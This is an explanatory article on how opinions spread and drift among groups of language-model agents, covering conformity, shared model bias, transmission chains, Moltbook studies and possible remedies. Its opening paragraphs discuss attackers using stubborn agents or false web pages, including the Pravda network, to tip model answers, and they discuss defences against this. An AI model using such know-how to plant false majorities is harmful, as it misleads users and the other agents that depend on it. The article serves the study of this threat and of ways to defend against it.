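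Reasoning before answering has a similar limit. Hussain and Nielbo found that it helps mainly where a model can work out the answer. A model cannot establish by reasoning alone whether a village has changed hands, although reasoning may prompt it to compare its sources. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert, told NPR that asking a chatbot to look at the evidence again usually produces a better answer. He was describing his experience, not a controlled result, and the retries by Hao and colleagues showed that models often change their answers just because someone asks again.

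Permanent dissenters give a group of agents only limited protection against a false majority. In a group of 50 ordinary agents with a majority force of 2 and no leaning, an attacker would need 10 stubborn agents to tip the group. By De Marzo's formula, adding five agents who never abandon the original view raises that number only to 12, and adding ten raises it to 15. Such dissenters are more useful for recovery. Once the attacker's agents had left, ten dissenters would be enough to bring the group back to its original view, though five would not. They would defend that view just as firmly if it were wrong.

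Most of these measures also risk making a model resist honest majorities, as the prompts tested by Hussain and Nielbo did. Filling data voids avoids that problem, because it gives the model better evidence and raises the number of false pages an attacker needs. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search companies work with news organisations to do this in advance. Wack and colleagues found that fact-checking articles may also greatly improve a model's answers once they are in its training data.

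Schroeder and colleagues also propose making attacks harder by having platforms look for coordinated accounts and verify that a real person is behind each account, without necessarily revealing who. They acknowledge that millions of people have no identity documents and that attackers can hijack verified accounts. Verification would also do little against the Pravda network, because it publishes on its own websites.

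## How opinions drift when outputs are copied again

Opinions can also shift without an attack. For example, one model summarises a discussion, a second answers a question from the summary, and a third finds that answer on the web. Researchers call gradual change along such a chain "drift", but they use the word for three different processes. A view can disappear by chance because each round of copying includes only a limited number of examples. Conformist transmission can enlarge the majority. Each copier can also shift what it passes on towards its own existing biases.

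### Chance, conformity and a steady pull

Suppose 60 per cent of 50 agents hold view A, and in each round every agent copies one randomly chosen member of the previous round. The expected share of A stays at 60 per cent, but the actual share typically moves by about seven percentage points in the first round, and eventually everyone holds the same view. That view is A in 60 per cent of runs, because each run ends with A at either 0 or 100 per cent and the average over many runs must still be 60 per cent. Reaching full agreement takes an average of about 67 rounds for 50 agents and 20 times as long for 1,000, according to the standard approximation from population genetics.

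Conformity shifts opinions much faster. Under the power form of the adoption curve with an exponent of 2, each round squares the odds of A. Over three rounds, the odds rise from 1.5 to 2.25, 5.1 and then 25.6, so A's share grows from 60 per cent to 69, 84 and then 96 per cent.

To illustrate the steady pull, suppose that each learner starts out expecting only 20 per cent of people to hold A, then reads ten examples. If that expectation counts as much as two examples, and p is the current share holding A, the share in the next round is (10p + 0.4)/12. Each round closes a sixth of the gap between the current share and 20 per cent.

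| Process | Share of A after 1, 2 and 3 rounds, from 60% | Final result from 60% | Final result from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 60%, 60%, 60% on average | A takes over in 60% of runs | A takes over in 10% of runs |
| Conformity | 69%, 84%, 96% | A takes over | A dies out |
| Steady pull | 53%, 48%, 43% | A settles at 20% | A settles at 20% |

An experimenter can therefore tell the processes apart by repeating runs and varying the starting shares. With chance, different views win across repeated runs from the same starting shares. Conformity favours whichever view was more common at the start, and a steady pull leads to the same outcome whatever the starting shares.

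*Culture without copying or selection* uses the term "convergent transformation" for this steady pull, which arises because copiers alter the content in some ways more often than in others. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) recounts an important case that Griffiths and Kalish proved in 2007. If each learner in a chain updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and then produces the examples for the next learner, the chain converges to the learners' prior, whatever the first examples were. It converges faster when each learner reads fewer examples. With 98 examples instead of ten, the pull described above would close only 2 per cent of the gap per round.

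Psychologists use such chains to measure what people expect before they see any evidence, and *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) applies the method to language models. The proof assumes that all learners share one prior and choose their answers at random according to their updated beliefs. A model that always gives its most probable answer breaks the second assumption, so its chain may not end at its prior.

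### When a shared bias defeats conformity

Conformity and a steady bias can act on the same group. Morgan and Thompson (2020) modeled both together, with conformists estimating the size of the majority from a limited number of observations. Bias can distort that estimate, and in the model even a weak bias often erased traditions that conformity would otherwise have sustained. Manning, Thompson and Morgan (2024), in *Norm reinforcement, not conformity or environmental factors*, report the conclusion that conformity can keep groups different from one another only if it is strong or there is no bias.

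The supplement to *Norm reinforcement, not conformity or environmental factors* explains that a bias towards view B is mathematically the same as seeing b extra people who hold B. If a learner observes N people and a share p of them hold A, it estimates A's share as

pN/(N + b).

The learner then conforms to its estimate instead of the true share. Suppose it observes ten people and b is 1. When 60 per cent hold A, the learner estimates A's share as 6/11, or 55 per cent. Squaring the odds gives it a 59 per cent chance of adopting A, slightly below A's current share. A's majority therefore shrinks until A eventually disappears, although without the bias, conformity would have led everyone to adopt A.

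The table gives the results for larger biases, using the power form with an exponent of 2. The last column is for learners who always adopt the view they believe the majority holds.

| Imaginary supporters of B per ten real observations | Starting share A needs to survive | Share at which A then settles | Starting share A needs under full conformity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | over 50% | 100% | over 50% |
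| 1 | over 61% | 98.7% | over 55% |
| 2 | over 80% | 90% | over 60% |
| 3 | A always dies out | – | over 65% |

Copies of one language model share the same leanings, so every group they form is biased in the same direction. The mathematical model predicts that groups with different starting majorities will end up alike unless their conformity is strong enough to resist the bias. With an exponent of 2, A can survive only if learners who see an even split choose B no more than two thirds of the time. De Marzo's formula sets a similar limit, and many of the opinion pairs in De Marzo's simulations fell within it, which allowed metastable states. Shared bias therefore overrides the starting majority for some language models and topics, but not all.

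Manning and colleagues looked for other forces that could preserve a tradition. In their simulations, arbitrary differences between groups lasted when members did better by following their own group's norms and others copied the successful ones. The points for matching a partner in the naming game are a simple version of this reward, but they did not preserve the weaker name in groups of Llama 3.1 70B agents.

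### Chains of models

The first experiments on repeated copying by language models used a method from psychology called the transmission chain, in which each participant retells what the previous one wrote. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Content Biases in Transmission Chain Experiments* (Acerbi and Stubbersfield, 2025) summarises five experiments with ChatGPT-3, first published in 2023, that reused stories from studies of people. Like people, the model was more likely to pass on content that was negative, social, threatening, biologically counterintuitive or in line with gender stereotypes.

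In *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models* (2024), Perez and colleagues moved from single chains to groups. They built software that simulates populations of models playing characters, so that researchers could study how personality and background affect what agents select, change and pass on. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024), they evaluated models using the idea of a cultural attractor, a form that content tends towards over repeated retellings.

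In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed texts through chains of 100 successive calls to Gemini 3.0 Flash and ran each chain 100 times. Each call received only the previous text and an instruction to share the important parts with the next AI agent.

One set of chains began with ten texts that made the same factual claims about artificial sweeteners with different degrees of confidence, from "speculative" to "mathematical fact". On a scale from 0 to 10, their confidence ranged from 2.4 to 7.2 at the start, and all ten ended close to 4.4. The hedged texts became more confident and the confident ones less so, which fits a steady pull toward one level of confidence. Random changes would have scattered the results. There was also no majority to conform to, because each call included only one text.

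Other chains began with a text presenting three perspectives on the use of personal data. On average, only 0.91 of the three remained, and the share of texts acknowledging that every approach had a drawback fell from 100 to 59 per cent. Shortening may explain part of this loss, because a perspective counted as present only if at least two of its keywords appeared. In a separate set of chains, a news article shrank from 195 words to about 50. The instruction to pass on the important parts also encourages cuts.

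The researchers found little sign that the losses favoured one political side. When a text contained four arguments about a policy, the chains preserved 19 per cent of the key ideas in arguments for the policy and 20 per cent of those in arguments against it. They preserved more of the key ideas in arguments people find strong (25 per cent) than in weak ones (14 per cent). But these chains used only one model and covered only two issues, housing and a controversial campus speaker.

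Chains of this kind can reveal a shared bias but not conformity, since each model has only one demonstrator. They could still affect conformity later, because quotes and hedges were among the first things to disappear from the news article, and a reader who cannot see who said what cannot count independent sources.

### Discussions with and without peers

Conformity and shared bias can push a group discussion in opposite directions. *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026) reports 150 simulations in which groups started with a large majority for or against bitcoin or veganism. Groups that began against bitcoin tended to stay against it, while groups that began in favour could end up against it. On veganism, the bias was towards approval. Conformity alone would have preserved the starting majority, so these reversals suggest a shared bias strong enough to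 overcome conformity.

Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, measured the two influences separately. Pairs of agents running on the same model argued for five rounds about one of 12 statements, each starting from an assigned opinion between −2 and 2. The researchers then fitted a formula for how far an agent moved in each round. Its two main terms were

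α × (partner's opinion − own opinion) + β × (model's default − own opinion).

The first term pulls the agents together, and the second pulls both towards the same default. If the first acted alone, two agents who started at 2 and −1 would meet at 0.5. A default of 1.5 would also raise their average towards 1.5, so the formula can separate the two influences. Smaller terms covered a habit of agreeing with any statement and the effect of the first opinion voiced. All the effects faded over the rounds.

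The default explained more of the movement than any other single term in all six models. It was usually close to the opinion a model gave when asked without an assigned view. Training versions of Mixtral on messages with different opinions about climate change moved the default accordingly, which is good evidence that it comes from what a model has learned. In the two more capable models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok 4.1 Fast, the partner tended to have a larger effect than the default, but these models' opinions also moved least overall. The study separates social influence from shared bias, but it cannot identify conformity because there was no majority with only two agents.

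Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026), in *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, had ten agents with different personas discuss subsidies for electric cars for 20 rounds and answer the same six survey questions after each round. In the control, the agents answered the survey 20 times without any discussion. The table shows the spread of opinion at the end, measured as a standard deviation on a scale from −1 to 1. The spread was 0.47 at the start.

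| Model | After discussion | Without discussion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.34 | 0.60 | −0.26 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.12 | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.16 | 0.14 | +0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.36 | 0.27 | +0.09 |

Claude Opus 5's agents converged just as much in the control, where they heard from no other agents, so discussion doesn't explain their agreement. GPT-4.1's agents moved further apart in the control, so discussion had a larger effect on them than the fall from 0.47 to 0.34 suggests.

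The result for Claude Opus 5 changed when the personas committed agents firmly to one side. No agent switched sides without discussion, but 40 per cent did with it, and the final spread fell from 0.41 to 0.18. Peers clearly influenced these agents, but the agents could have been following the larger side, moving towards the average or responding to good arguments. Repeating the test with seven committed agents against three, and then with the sides reversed, would show whether the size of each side mattered. The control also has a weakness, because its agents did not write statements, and writing may itself change or harden a position.

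### When luck picks the winner

Agents may come to agree without conformity or a shared bias. In *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, Tanaka (2026) studied a naming game without rewards, in which one agent at a time names an object and another adds that name to its memory. An early random choice becomes evidence for the next agent, so chance alone can produce a shared name. Tanaka calls this process memetic drift.

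As in the naming games of Flint and colleagues, a slight preference for one name becomes more decisive as the group grows. In Tanaka's approximation for two names that start level, the preferred name wins with probability

1/(1 + e^(−Γ)), where Γ = mNh/α.

Suppose each message contains one name, and a listener moves a fifth of the way towards each message. A slight preference multiplies the odds of saying the favoured name by e^0.01, so an otherwise undecided speaker says it 50.25 per cent of the time. That name wins 60 per cent of the time among 8 agents, 73 per cent among 20 and 99.3 per cent among 100. In experiments with GPT-4o, "dog" and "cat" each won some games among 8 agents, but "cat" won every game among 800.

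Tanaka also tested how long groups take to agree. In groups running on GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, the number of interactions grew roughly with the square of the number of agents, as the theory of chance drift predicts, so the time per agent grew roughly in proportion to the group's size. A strongly conformist group should leave an even split much sooner, because any small lead tends to grow, and its time per agent should grow only with the logarithm of the group's size. Tanaka's result therefore counts against strong conformity in this task. GPT-4o did conform in De Marzo's experiment with letters, but there it saw everyone's current opinion in one list, and it may respond differently when it receives names one at a time.

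### Moltbook

Researchers can observe copying outside the laboratory on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. It works like Reddit, with posts, comments and votes, and people write the agents' instructions. For *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) collected about 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments from about 185,000 active agents over the site's first eight months.

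Much of the activity on Moltbook resembled that of people online. A few posts attracted most of the comments, and interest in a post usually faded within hours. But a Moltbook post with ten times as many comments as another has only about six times as many upvotes, compared with about ten times as many on Reddit.

None of this measures whether agents adopt a majority's stance. Comments could concentrate on a few posts without any conformity, because a feed that ranks posts by score shows popular posts to more agents. The agents are also not independent, since the security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million registered accounts, an average of 88 each. One person's agents may agree because they share instructions.

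Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, looked for convergence in the text of agents' posts. They converted each post into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compared posts from different days. The average post soon became almost the same from day to day, but individual posts stayed very different from one another. Agents barely changed their writing in response to votes or to the agents they had talked to. The researchers suggest that an agent's posts reflect its underlying model or its first prompt more than its interactions with others.

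This is some evidence against strong mutual influence, but weak evidence about stances. An average over thousands of posts a day will stay stable as long as the mix of topics does. Similarity of meaning also depends mostly on topic, so a post praising a policy and one attacking it can count as close. The data also cover only the site's first weeks. To detect conformity, researchers would have to choose threads with two clear sides, randomize which comments an agent sees first, and record which side it takes.

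### What would slow the drift

Adding fresh human text to each round counteracts both conformity and a steady pull, but small amounts do not stop either. Suppose 60 per cent of people hold A, and some of the text in each round comes directly from people. The table shows where A settles in a large population under the two rules used earlier.

| Fresh human text in each round | Steady pull towards 20% | Conformity with an exponent of 2 |
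|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 100% |
| 10% | 36% | 96% |
| 50% | 54% | 75% |

Even a tenth of fresh human text keeps the minority view from vanishing and guards against losing it by chance. But that text has to reflect what people think independently of the models. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) reports that people resisted expressions they took to be AI-generated but favoured those close to the group's norm. As the share of agents rose, the range of expression narrowed, the pressure to conform grew and the resistance weakened. Text from people in such a group would be less independent of the models than it appears.

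Mixing models helps reduce bias only if their biases differ, and most of the models De Marzo's group tested leaned the same way on the same questions. Even opposite biases need not cancel out. Suppose half the learners expect 20 per cent of people to hold A and give that expectation as much weight as two examples, while the other half expect 80 per cent and give it as much weight as ten. If each learner reads ten examples, A's share settles at 65 per cent instead of 50, because the examples shift the second group's estimates less.

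Memory slows change because old views still carry weight. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) describes a simulation without language models in which agents with longer memories took longer to adopt a new convention and visibly switched back more often along the way. *Competing Influence in LLM Populations* (2026) describes earlier work that kept each agent's initial opinion available in every round. In the table's arithmetic, keeping some of the original text has the same effect as adding fresh human text, as long as people's views have not changed since.

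The content of an agent's memory matters as much as its length. In the experiment by Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues, each agent saw its own recent opinions, yet the agents running on Claude Opus 5 lost most of their differences in opinion without hearing from anyone. A record of recent answers changes as opinions drift. Keeping a record of the first answers instead avoids this problem, but it also preserves views that an agent had good reason to give up.
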